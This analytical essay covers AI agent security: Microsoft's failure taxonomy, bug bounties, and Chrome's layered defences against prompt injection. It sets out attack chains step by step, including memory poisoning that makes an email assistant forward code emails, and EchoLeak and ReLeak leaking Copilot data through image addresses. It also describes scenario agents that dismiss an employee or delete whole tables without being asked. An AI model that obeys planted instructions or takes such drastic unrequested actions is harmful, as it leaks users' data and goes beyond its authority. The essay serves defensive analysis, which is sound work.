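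NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports different weaknesses. Over six months, the company's red team kept finding the same four problems: agents responded to people who shouldn't have had access, their tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited their outgoing network connections, and they held passwords and keys in readable form. Most of these agents were connected to chat services, and several would use one person's credentials for anyone on the internal network. An attacker who can message such an agent has less need to defeat an approval step. NVIDIA gives no counts either, but the difference suggests that a red team's findings depend heavily on which agents it tests.

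Mondaq reports that during 90 days of monitoring AI systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, malicious links passed through model and tool outputs made up 52 per cent of observed attack activity. Jailbreaks accounted for 16 per cent, abuse of tools and agents for 12 per cent, and abuse of identities and credentials for 10 per cent. The figures cover attacks that Microsoft's monitoring recognised, whether or not they succeeded. They don't contradict the red team's findings, since attackers may prefer methods that take little effort to repeat at scale, and an attempt to get round an approval step could fall under several of these categories.

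Agreement between Microsoft's taxonomy and other lists is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose rankings of common software weaknesses many developers follow, has published a top ten list of risks for agents. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI*, Pete Bryan, who led the 2025 taxonomy, says that the AI Red Team helped to shape that list. The taxonomy also lists earlier OWASP work on agents among its influences.

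## Where the line between safety and security failures falls

In Microsoft's taxonomy, a security failure involves a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so an engineer can identify one by looking at what happened to the system. The definition of a safety failure is looser, because Bryan and colleagues base the scope of "responsible" AI on a company policy, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and describe harm to users or society only as the typical result. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) changes "typically" to "often". One failure can therefore meet both definitions, and all six novel security entries list harm to users among their effects.

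### Entries that could go in either column

In the scenario for "excessive agency", a manager asks a personnel agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution. It processes the termination and removes the employee from the company's systems without consulting the manager. Microsoft classifies this as a security failure, although no attack took place.

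In another example, a user discussing one person's record tells a database agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Microsoft classifies this as a safety failure caused by misinterpreted instructions. In both cases the agent did something drastic that the user hadn't requested. Bryan and colleagues might reply that the personnel agent had more access than an adviser needs, whereas a database agent has to be able to delete things. But an agent that only removes single records doesn't need permission to delete tables.

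Microsoft also puts the agent that deletes existing records to make room for new ones in the safety column, under an entry about putting an objective ahead of users' safety. The entry's other scenario, in which a laboratory agent told to produce a harmful compound goes ahead while people are in the room, clearly belongs there. The database scenario mentions no injury to anyone. The company loses its data, which is a loss of integrity and availability. Microsoft seems to have grouped the two scenarios because both agents pursue their objective at any cost, and then chosen the column that suits the more dangerous one.

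Both safety and security failures can lead a user to approve an action they would have refused had they understood it. The vague request to send an email, which let a sensitive document reach the wrong people, is a safety failure. It is a security failure when an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent's logic to make it attempt a malicious action repeatedly, and the user eventually tires of reading the approval requests and approves.

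The uninformative request also resembles "loss of data provenance", which is classed as a security failure, in that both are leaks involving no attacker. In loss of data provenance, agents pass classified data among themselves and the labels marking it as classified are lost along the way. The final filter then doesn't recognise the data as classified and shows it to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

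### Three rules for sorting them

An engineer could sort these cases by consequence, calling a failure a security failure if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. She could sort by cause and reserve "security" for attacks. Or she could sort by who or what was harmed, treating injuries to people as safety failures and damage to an organisation's systems or data as security failures.

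| Case | Microsoft's column | By consequence | By cause | By who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel agent dismisses an employee | Security | Security, if the dismissal counts as unauthorised | Safety | Safety |
| Agent deletes a table instead of a record | Safety | Security | Safety | Security |
| Agent deletes records to free space | Safety | Security | Safety | Security |
| Uninformative request leads to a leak | Safety | Security | Safety | Depends on whose information leaked |
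| Flood of requests wears the user down | Security | Security | Security | Depends on the action approved |
| Lost labels expose classified data | Security | Security | Safety | Depends on whose information leaked |

None of the rules reproduces all of Microsoft's choices. Sorting by cause agrees with four of the six, and sorting by consequence agrees with three. Sorting by who is harmed disagrees with Microsoft in every case it can settle. That rule also has trouble classifying the harm to the dismissed employee, because she isn't a user of the agent (the manager is) and can hardly count as "society at large".

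Her case is also hard to classify under the rule based on consequence. The agent had valid access to the dismissal function, so it violated integrity only if its authority had to come from the manager's request, which was for advice.

Microsoft's sorting makes more sense as a guess about who would know how to fix each failure. Security engineers know how to remove unnecessary access and keep labels attached to data. Writing a clear approval request, or getting a model to work out what "it" refers to, is a job for interface designers and the people who train models. Bryan and colleagues don't state such a rule, and the agent that ran out of storage doesn't fit it well, since the obvious fix is to remove its permission to delete.

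### Sorting by intent

Researchers who want a clearer distinction between safety and security failures usually classify them by cause. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks while keeping its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under these definitions, the dismissal and the lost labels are both safety failures.

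They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that noise has altered the text. An adversary called Eve could alter the message in the same way, but Bob's check would miss it because she can also replace the checksum with one that matches. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which is also calculated from the message but requires a secret key that only they have.

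The example shows why engineers need to know whether they face an adversary. It is weaker evidence that safety and security should be separate fields, because the authentication code would also detect noise. Limits on an agent's permissions also work against both accidents and attacks. Other protections help with only one kind of failure. An injection classifier does not help when an instruction contains an ambiguous "it", and asking "Which record do you mean?" gives little protection against an attacker who can supply the answer.

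Intent is also a poor way to separate safety failures from security failures when an incident has two causes. Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security attack, but they count a model's excessive trust in what it reads as a safety flaw that makes the attack easier. If an injected email leads an agent to delete a database, a security attack has exploited a safety flaw. Lin and colleagues also expect measures in one field to cause problems in the other. Explanations of a system's behavior make it easier to debug but may reveal its weaknesses to an attacker, as in Microsoft's 2026 entry on capability disclosure.

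*AI Safety vs. AI Security* ends by recommending that organisations manage safety and security together, with joint testing, integrated incident response and teams drawn from both fields. This is harder because the two terms have long overlapped. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments, includes malicious use under "safety", so the term also covers attacks.

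Google uses "security" as the broader term. Díaz and colleagues call rogue actions "a primary security risk", whether or not an attacker caused them, so the dismissal and both deletions would count as security failures. The two leaks are sensitive data disclosures, whoever caused them. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for finance, also uses a broad category. Its catalogue lists Google's "rogue actions" and OWASP's "excessive agency" as equivalents of a single threat, and includes least privilege for plugins among the controls.

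Engineers can use Google's category to record a failure before they know its cause, but they still have to find the cause before choosing a remedy, and the category doesn't help them find it.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in agent software separately by type, symptom and root cause. Under this scheme, the personnel agent's symptom would be an unrequested dismissal and its root cause would probably be excessive access. Nobody would have to decide whether the failure was one of safety or security. That suits people repairing software, but a company still has to decide who receives the report.

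### Should there be two columns?

The best reason to separate safety failures from security failures is that attackers adapt. Suppose an agent handles 100 deletion requests a day and misreads one in 10,000. The company would expect a mistake about every hundred days, and with good backups it might reasonably accept that. But an attacker who finds wording that triggers the mistake can cause it at will, so the low average rate is no longer reassuring. Testers can therefore measure accidents by sampling ordinary use and counting errors, but to find attacks they have to search for the worst inputs.

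Separate columns also suit the way companies divide work. Employment lawyers and bias specialists can help more with a case of unfair dismissal than people who investigate intrusions. Lin and colleagues add that funders and regulators can direct money and rules more precisely if they know which kind of risk they are addressing. The right time to publish may also differ. Researchers normally keep a security flaw private until the supplier has fixed it, because the details would help attackers. A warning that agents sometimes misread "get rid of it" would help attackers very little, and other companies could use it immediately.

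The same flaw can be a safety failure or a security failure, depending on whether someone exploits it deliberately. In Microsoft's scenario, an agent deletes old records when storage runs low, and the loss is an accident. But someone who is allowed to add records could deliberately fill the database to get the agent to delete everything else. The fix would be the same in both cases, though only the second would interest a team that looks for attackers.

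A case with features of both safety and security failures may also end up with two owners or none. If the dismissed employee complains, the security team could find that every access check passed and no intruder was involved, and close the case. The responsible AI team could test the model for bias, find none, and close it as well. Both teams would have done their jobs properly, but the agent could still dismiss people.

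Sorting by cause is also impractical in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause. Finding out whether a planted instruction influenced the agent can take many runs, while the consequence is visible immediately. It makes more sense to decide whom to alert based on what has been lost, and to sort by cause once investigators know enough to choose a repair.

Microsoft's responsible AI training covers subjects that the company's own definitions place mostly under security. SecurityBrief US reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had given the training to nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers over the past year, and that it included threat modelling for agents and defences against prompt injection.

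### Alerts, vulnerability numbers and rewards

The column matters most when someone outside the company reports a failure. The Microsoft Security Response Center handles reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products and rates their severity on a scale known informally as the "bug bar". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the scale to AI. On The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd said of the AI version that "at the moment, we're focused on security issues".

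The later version of the classification covers more. Microsoft still rates an attack that manipulates a model's response by its "resulting security impact", and assesses "content-related issues" separately. It also thanks people who report AI safety problems on a different page from security researchers. This division works for an injection that leaks email and for a chatbot that produces something offensive. The unrequested dismissal is harder to classify because it involves neither an exploited vulnerability nor objectionable content.

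OpenAI treats the hijacking of agents as a safety problem, whereas Microsoft treats it as a security failure. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty alongside its security bounty, to reward reports of serious risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The first risk it lists is attacker-written text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Reports about access beyond a user's permissions go to the security bounty instead. The teams for both bounties review the reports and may move them between programmes according to "scope and ownership".

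That transfer rule is a practical way to handle a case with no owner. The programme also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, even without an attacker, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. For example, someone whose OpenAI agent dismissed an employee without being asked might have a valid report. However, outsiders can't easily check how the rule works. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that OpenAI doesn't disclose which reports it has accepted or why.

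The bounty's conditions also exclude some real risks. A hijacking has to work at least half the time to qualify. A malicious email that worked one time in five would not qualify, but an attacker who sent ten of them would have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Although Google uses a single category, it distinguishes problems by cause when it pays bug bounties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists rogue actions among the qualifying problems. It also reports that one panel now judges security and abuse reports together and pays whichever reward is higher, which removes a boundary that a reporter might otherwise get stuck on. But in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, presented at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo described these rogue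 actions as "caused by indirect prompt injection". That wording excludes accidents such as the email to the wrong Mike.

Bug bounties favour attacks over accidents because rewards depend on reports that a panel can compare. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company left jailbreaks out of its bounties partly because they usually affect only the session of the person who enters them. It was also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same, and Google pays only the first person to report a problem. Accidents are even harder to compare, since an agent may misread a sentence one day and handle it correctly the next.

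Attacks, unlike accidents, also tend to get a vulnerability number. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly listed software flaw an identifier, so that customers and suppliers know they mean the same one. One of the flaws that auditors found in OpenClaw, the agent software in *Agents of Chaos*, is CVE-2026-25253, which lets an attacker run code on a victim's computer after a single click. An administrator can look up the number to check whether her version has the flaw. If a company gives a personnel agent too much access, the fault lies in that company's settings, and there may be no product flaw to number.

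Severity scores have the same bias. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* explains that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which many bounty programmes use to set payments, combines the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability with how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Intigriti sells bounty services and would benefit from new kinds of scoring, but its description of the problem is sound. If an agent destroyed a whole database with no attacker involved, the damage would score highly, but the questions about exploitation would have no sensible answer.

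### The seven additions of 2026

The 2025 grid has 16 security entries and 11 safety entries. Microsoft added seven failures in June 2026. It didn't label them as security or safety in its announcement, but all seven involve an attacker and fit the definition of a security failure. If Microsoft kept every earlier entry, the list now has 23 security entries and 11 safety entries, and safety's share has fallen from 41 per cent to 32 per cent.

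Some of this imbalance is reasonable. Attackers keep inventing methods, and testers need a name for each one because a defence against hidden text in a picture may not stop a deceptive tool description. "Misinterpretation of instructions" can cover many accidents without a new entry every year. The number of entries also doesn't measure how much harm the failures in each column cause.

The additions will still affect what companies test. Microsoft tells red teams to make all seven categories a mandatory part of their work and gives no similar instruction for the safety entries. It does advise companies to audit the design of approval requests "as a security control", which would bring uninformative requests, classed as a safety failure in 2025, to the attention of security teams. This would help users even without an attacker, because a request that shows an email's recipients also prevents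 honest mistakes.

The revision gave no such attention to failures that spread between agents without an attacker. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, includes cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error becomes another's input, in its account of how groups of agents go wrong. It also includes "monoculture collapse", in which many agents rely on the same or similar models and can make the same mistake at the same time. A company that updated its tests only by adding Microsoft's seven categories would not be looking for either.

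## Attacks on email assistants: Microsoft's memory test and EchoLeak

Two demonstrations from 2025 show what indirect prompt injection can do to an email assistant. In one, Microsoft's AI Red Team poisoned the memory of an assistant it had built for the test. In the other, outside researchers found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a stranger's email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. Copilot is a commercial product that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats.

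### The memory test

Giorgio Severi led the experiment, according to Microsoft. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each incoming email, it chose whether to reply, notify its user or ignore the message, and the team gave it one example of each choice. It had semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past events and procedural memory for how to do its work. It could search and write to all three and decided for itself what to save.

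The poisoned email arrived first. It looked like a colleague's question about software documentation, but it also asked the assistant to follow a new procedure of copying later emails about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored this in its semantic memory. The team then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three choices. The ten that called for a reply were all about internal code and APIs (the interfaces programs use to work with one another).

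In the first run, the assistant forwarded four of those ten to the attacker's address. It answered the other six without searching its memory, so the planted instruction never entered the prompt. The team then changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before replying to any email. After that, it searched every time, and Bryan and colleagues report that it forwarded more than 80 per cent.

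The attack works only if the assistant finds the planted instruction and then follows it. The success rate is therefore the share of emails that prompt a memory search, multiplied by the share of those searches after which the assistant follows the instruction. In the first run, the assistant searched its memory for four emails in ten and followed the instruction each time, so the success rate was 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the second, it searched its memory for every email, so the success rate depended only on how often it followed the instruction, and stayed above 0.8. A developer might well make the same change, because an assistant that ignores its notes gives worse replies. The search also helps the attacker by returning the entries that best match the current email, so an instruction about code turns up when someone writes about code.

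Storing the instruction among facts gave no protection, because a retrieved memory enters the prompt like any other text. With an early version of the poisoned email, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its replies, but the researchers found wording that made the forwarding much harder for the owner to notice. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a test of its ordinary work would have shown no problem.

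Ten emails are too few to estimate a rate. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 17 to 69 per cent (the Wilson 95 per cent interval). That range assumes independent trials, but all ten emails drew on one planted memory in one assistant. If the second run also used ten emails, "more than 80%" means nine or ten successes, but Bryan and colleagues don't give the count. The explanation for the increase is better supported than its size, because the team found the same cause for all six failures in the first run. The experiment didn't measure how much memory searches improve legitimate replies, which a developer would also need to know when deciding whether to restrict them.

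### EchoLeak

Aim Security, which specialised in protecting AI systems, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Its cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the researchers had needed about three months of reverse engineering.

The attacker only had to email an employee whose company used Copilot, with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. The employee didn't have to open the message. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it searched her mail and files for relevant material and could add the attacker's message to the prompt alongside the company's documents. The model then followed the planted instructions, picked out sensitive details and put them in a web address in its answer. Her application loaded the address automatically, as it would a picture, and the request carried the details out of the company.

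Microsoft had three protections in place: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which sites the application could load images from. Aim's researchers got past all three. They called the result an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company had led the model to use data that the sender had no right to see. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

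Microsoft scored the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe an attack that needs no privileges and no action by the user. Strictly speaking, the employee does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, but people who have Copilot normally use it that way.

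The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the whole repair took five months, according to Aim. Microsoft made the final changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

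Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of a kind of data theft he had already seen in a dozen products. His description fits the history better, because security researchers had reported leaks through image addresses before EchoLeak. Aim demonstrated the attack on a real product, but there is no known victim. EchoLeak was still important because it needed no click and affected a product that many companies had connected to their most sensitive files.

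In June 2025 researchers reported a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on OpenAI's ChatGPT. It targeted the Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have found no trace of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August.

### Where the two attacks fit

The memory test falls under both of Google's risks, because forwarding the mail is a rogue action that discloses sensitive data. In Microsoft's taxonomy, the attack begins as indirect prompt injection and becomes memory poisoning once the assistant saves the instruction. Its effect is action abuse, because the assistant kept doing its ordinary job while also forwarding the mail.

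EchoLeak is mainly a case of sensitive data disclosure. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, and the data leaked when the application displayed the answer, a stage that Díaz and colleagues call rendering. Google's paper had warned about data hidden in image addresses a month before Aim published. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy covers the start of the attack well, as indirect prompt injection, but has no entry for a leak through the display. The closest is "Insufficient isolation". An engineer who worked through the taxonomy might therefore check what her agent reads and which tools it can call, but not how its answers are displayed.

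### What would have stopped them

Several controls could have broken one chain or the other, though few would have broken both.

| Control | Memory test | EchoLeak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves each saved memory | Stops it if the user reads the request | No effect, since the attack used no memory | Frequent interruptions, and an assistant that learns less |
| Software asks before mail goes to anyone outside the conversation | Stops the forwarding | No effect, since nothing sends an email | An extra step whenever the user wants to bring someone in |
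| Answers can't load images or links from outside | No effect | Stops the leak | No outside pictures, and fewer links to sources |
| Outside email stays out of answers about internal work | Little help, since the sample email had a colleague's address | Stops it | Answers that miss what customers and suppliers wrote |
| The assistant can't read the most sensitive files | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | No help with the most sensitive work |

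For the memory test, the rule about recipients is the least burdensome defense. It works even if the classifier misses the poisoned email, the assistant saves the instruction and the model obeys it. It wouldn't make the assistant safe, because an outsider could still ask about the company's code and receive a helpful answer. Asking the user to approve each saved memory would stop the attack earlier. This is close to one of the two remedies that Bryan and colleagues propose but didn't test. However, a user who sees a note about a new email procedure may assume that it came from a colleague and approve it.

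The best place to stop EchoLeak was the display, since a business assistant is nearly as useful if its answers can't load images from unknown websites. A list of approved sites is a weaker version of this control, because it protects the company only if no service on the list forwards requests elsewhere. A service that did would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the steps of the attack, and strict control over what the application can load also comes out well in their table. They ran no experiments and call the comparison theoretical. It doesn't always agree with their text. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks a similar measure as failing to prevent the automatic leak. The text seems right, because an instruction that never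 enters the prompt can't influence the answer.

Limits on which files Copilot can read work only if the software applies them correctly. Microsoft lets companies attach sensitivity labels to emails and documents and exclude labelled material from Copilot. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reported in 2026 that a code error had led Copilot to summarise emails marked confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders. Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is true of the users, but an attacker's injected instructions run with the user's access, so the error would also have given an attacker more to steal.

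### Microsoft's defences since EchoLeak

In July 2025, a month after Aim's disclosure, Microsoft (2025) explained how it defends its products against indirect injection. One measure, Spotlighting, changes outside text before the model receives it. It puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between the words, or converts the text into a standard encoding that the model can read. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text altered this way. Another measure, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. Microsoft describes both as probabilistic, so some attacks will get through.

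Microsoft therefore aims to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. It compares this to the protections that stop a programming error from giving an attacker control of a computer. It limits what Copilot can read and blocks known routes for stealing data. It blocked one of these routes after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, and it says it looks for variants of any flaw reported to it. Where neither approach is enough, it asks for the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

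That last rule would have stopped the memory test if the user had noticed the extra recipient. It would also have prevented the assistant from answering mail while its owner was busy, which is a large part of its purpose. Microsoft acknowledges this drawback for users in general terms but doesn't measure it. Its researchers are also working on stricter methods that control how information moves through an agent. The company held a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked its defences, then released over 370,000 of their prompts for others to study.

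Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) describes protections much closer to the subject of the 2025 test. When Copilot saves a memory, classifiers remove suspected instructions from the text. Another check, Task Adherence, looks for explicit requests to save something that don't match what the user wanted. Copilot also records each memory update in the company's audit logs, where security staff can search for it. Microsoft's design principles include having software outside the model control access to memory and checking a saved memory again each time an agent retrieves it, because an entry that was safe to store may later become misleading.

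These measures are weaker than the 2025 paper's proposal to have someone or something outside the assistant validate every memory update. A classifier can miss a poisoned note, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email. One practical reason for the compromise is that Copilot usually saves memories in the background, when the user isn't there to approve them. Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks the checks stop. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described CoSnitch, a set of since-repaired Copilot flaws in which the security company Varonis had used lasting memory poisoning. Memory poisoning had thus worked on a commercial product as well as a test assistant, and Microsoft's red team was already finding it often in its own engagements.

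### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak returned to Copilot in 2026, by then working for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December the researchers published ReLeak, a set of three more ways for an unopened email to make Copilot send out private data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. One used images in Copilot's answers, another used documents it generated, and the third used the isolated environment where it runs code. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of them. The researchers didn't show all three working together, but an attacker needed only one.

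According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August and released the fixes between 17 September and 15 November. Each fix therefore took at most 109 days, somewhat less than the five months for EchoLeak. The flaw in the code environment received a severity score of 8.6. Cato knew of no customer data stolen this way.

Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it benefits when customers doubt Microsoft's, and three successful attacks don't show how many others the improved defences stopped. But the use of images is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's stated practice of looking for variants, because Rehberger and Aim had already reported that kind of leak. The researchers also found a way around the code environment's block on outgoing traffic, which Microsoft's documentation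 had described. Such a block is a fixed rule, the sort of defence that security engineers prefer to a classifier.

Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. EchoLeak took the team months of reverse engineering, but for ReLeak it used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. Microsoft can use the same method to test each new feature before release, but it has to find every way data can leak, including any created when Copilot becomes able to produce another type of file.

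## Chrome's browsing agent and Google's hybrid defence

Google combines fixed rules and model judgement in layers because neither is enough alone. In December 2025 it published a design that applies this hybrid defence to an agent in its Chrome browser, where almost any page may contain text written by a stranger.

### The policy engine

The policy engine checks each action an agent requests against rules written in advance. A rule can depend on the action itself (whether it spends money or can be undone) and on what the agent did earlier, such as reading untrusted data.

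Díaz and colleagues give the example of a spending rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Suppose an agent tries to make three purchases:

| Purchase | What the engine does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Allows it | Nothing beforehand, because no request appears |
| $300 | Pauses and asks | Approve or refuse |
| $800 | Blocks it | Buy the item herself |

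The rule depends only on the price, so it is easy to test, but an attacker can evade it by keeping each purchase below the threshold. Twenty purchases of $40 cost as much as the one that the engine blocked. A developer could add a limit on the daily total, since the engine can take earlier actions into account, but she would have to anticipate the attack.

Another rule in the paper stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. The rule would not have helped against an attacker nobody yet suspected.

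The paper's "summarize and send" example shows why such gaps are hard to close. A user asks her agent to summarise a report and email the summary to a new client. Later, an instruction planted in another document leads the agent to summarise a confidential file and email the summary to a thief. A rule that always allows or always blocks emails to unfamiliar addresses after the agent reads a document would treat both emails the same way. If the rule instead required the user's approval each time, she would have to spot the difference herself, many times a week.

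Google Cloud now offers a "semantic policy engine" that checks tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass Amherst. Such an engine could distinguish the client from the thief, but it would have to interpret what the user meant, whereas a $500 limit requires no interpretation.

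### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

The second layer uses AI models to judge context. It includes training models to resist attacks and using guard models, smaller classifiers that check an agent's inputs or outputs. A model can also examine the agent's plan and estimate the probability of a bad outcome.

In the theft above, a guard model might detect the planted command, and a model that examined the plan might detect that the user never mentioned the recipient, without anyone having written a rule for either. But Díaz and colleagues concede that a new kind of attack can fool these models and that their failures can be unpredictable. They consider this layer inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions. Chrome's guidance for agent developers, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, states more bluntly that it is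 "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

The paper also suggests letting a high risk estimate trigger stricter rules. Developers should be careful about letting a low estimate loosen them. If a low estimate can waive the approval request for a $300 purchase, an attacker who fools the model also gets past the spending rule, whereas an estimate that can only tighten the rule gives the attacker nothing the rule didn't already allow.

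### How Chrome checks an action

Chrome's agent works in the user's browser, where she may be signed in to her email, her bank and her employer's systems. Browsers normally keep these apart through the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is a web address's protocol, host name and port number, so pages on the same host usually share one. An agent can get round this separation by reading one site and typing into another. Parker (2025) observes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a hijacked agent with no limits would in effect bypass the browser's isolation of sites.

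A user might ask the agent to find a T-shirt in an online shop where one of the reviews contains an instruction to copy her email into a form on another site. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the page and chooses the next step. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, the marking technique Microsoft also uses, to steer it towards the user's instructions. While the planner works, a classifier checks the page for prompt injection. If it detects text that deliberately targets the model, Chrome doesn't act on that text.

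If the classifier misses the review and the planner follows it, the planner will propose opening the user's webmail. Parker's design keeps two lists of sites, called origin sets, for each session. The agent may read sites on the read-only list, and may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. The planner can't add sites to either list. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted page content, decides whether a site is relevant to the task, so it should reject webmail when the task is buying a T-shirt. Chrome also withholds frames (sections of a page loaded from another site, such as advertisements) from the agent if their sites aren't on the lists.

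The planner might instead write a web address that contains private data, as in EchoLeak. Chrome allows model-written addresses only if they are known and public, and an address made up to carry one person's private data normally would not be.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it vetoes any action that does not serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. If it fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user. The design draws partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model.

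Finally, Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password. Before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to complete the step.

| Part of the design | Type | What it depends on |
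|---|---|---|
| Training and spotlighting | Model-based | The planner ignoring planted text |
| Injection classifier | Model-based | A model recognising an attack |
| Origin sets | Mixed | A model judges which sites are relevant, and software enforces the lists |
| Check on addresses the model writes | Deterministic | Whether the address is known and public |
| User Alignment Critic | Model-based | A model's judgement, although software limits what it receives |
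| Confirmation for sensitive sites | Deterministic | A list of sites |
| Confirmation for saved passwords | Deterministic | Chrome asking before it signs in |
| Confirmation for purchases and messages | Model-based | A classifier recognising a consequential action |
| Automated attack testing | Mixed | Researchers write the first attacks and models produce variations |

Most of the protection against spending money or sending messages is therefore model-based. This is weaker than Google's own paper recommends, since a rule like the $500 limit could apply on a shop's payment page. It also falls short of Microsoft's later advice that fixed rules should decide when an agent asks for approval. But Chrome has a harder problem than an agent with a fixed set of tools. Software can read the price in a call to a "buy" tool, while a purchase on the web is a click on a button, and each shop builds its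 buttons differently.

The first release tracked only the read-writable set, which made it simpler than the full design. Parker attributes this choice to the difficulty of setting the balance before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks, but doesn't explain the consequences. If Chrome left reading unrestricted, the agent could take in text and private data from irrelevant sites. If Chrome instead put every site the agent needed on the one list, the agent could act on sites it only had to read.

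Google tests the design with software that builds malicious sites in an isolated environment. The tests focus on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm. Engineers use the share of attacks that succeed to check whether a change has made the agent safer, but Parker publishes no rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the layers work.

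Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through these defences. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) reports that an indirect injection qualifies if it makes the agent take a rogue action without confirmation, extracts sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or gets past a defence that should have stopped it. A researcher could earn a reward for defeating the critic even if another layer would probably have caught the attack. Google can then learn about a weak layer before an attacker combines it with others.

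### From design to product

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) lists shopping and comparing flight and hotel prices among its uses. By October, paying subscribers in India could use it on desktop computers and Android phones (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, 2026).

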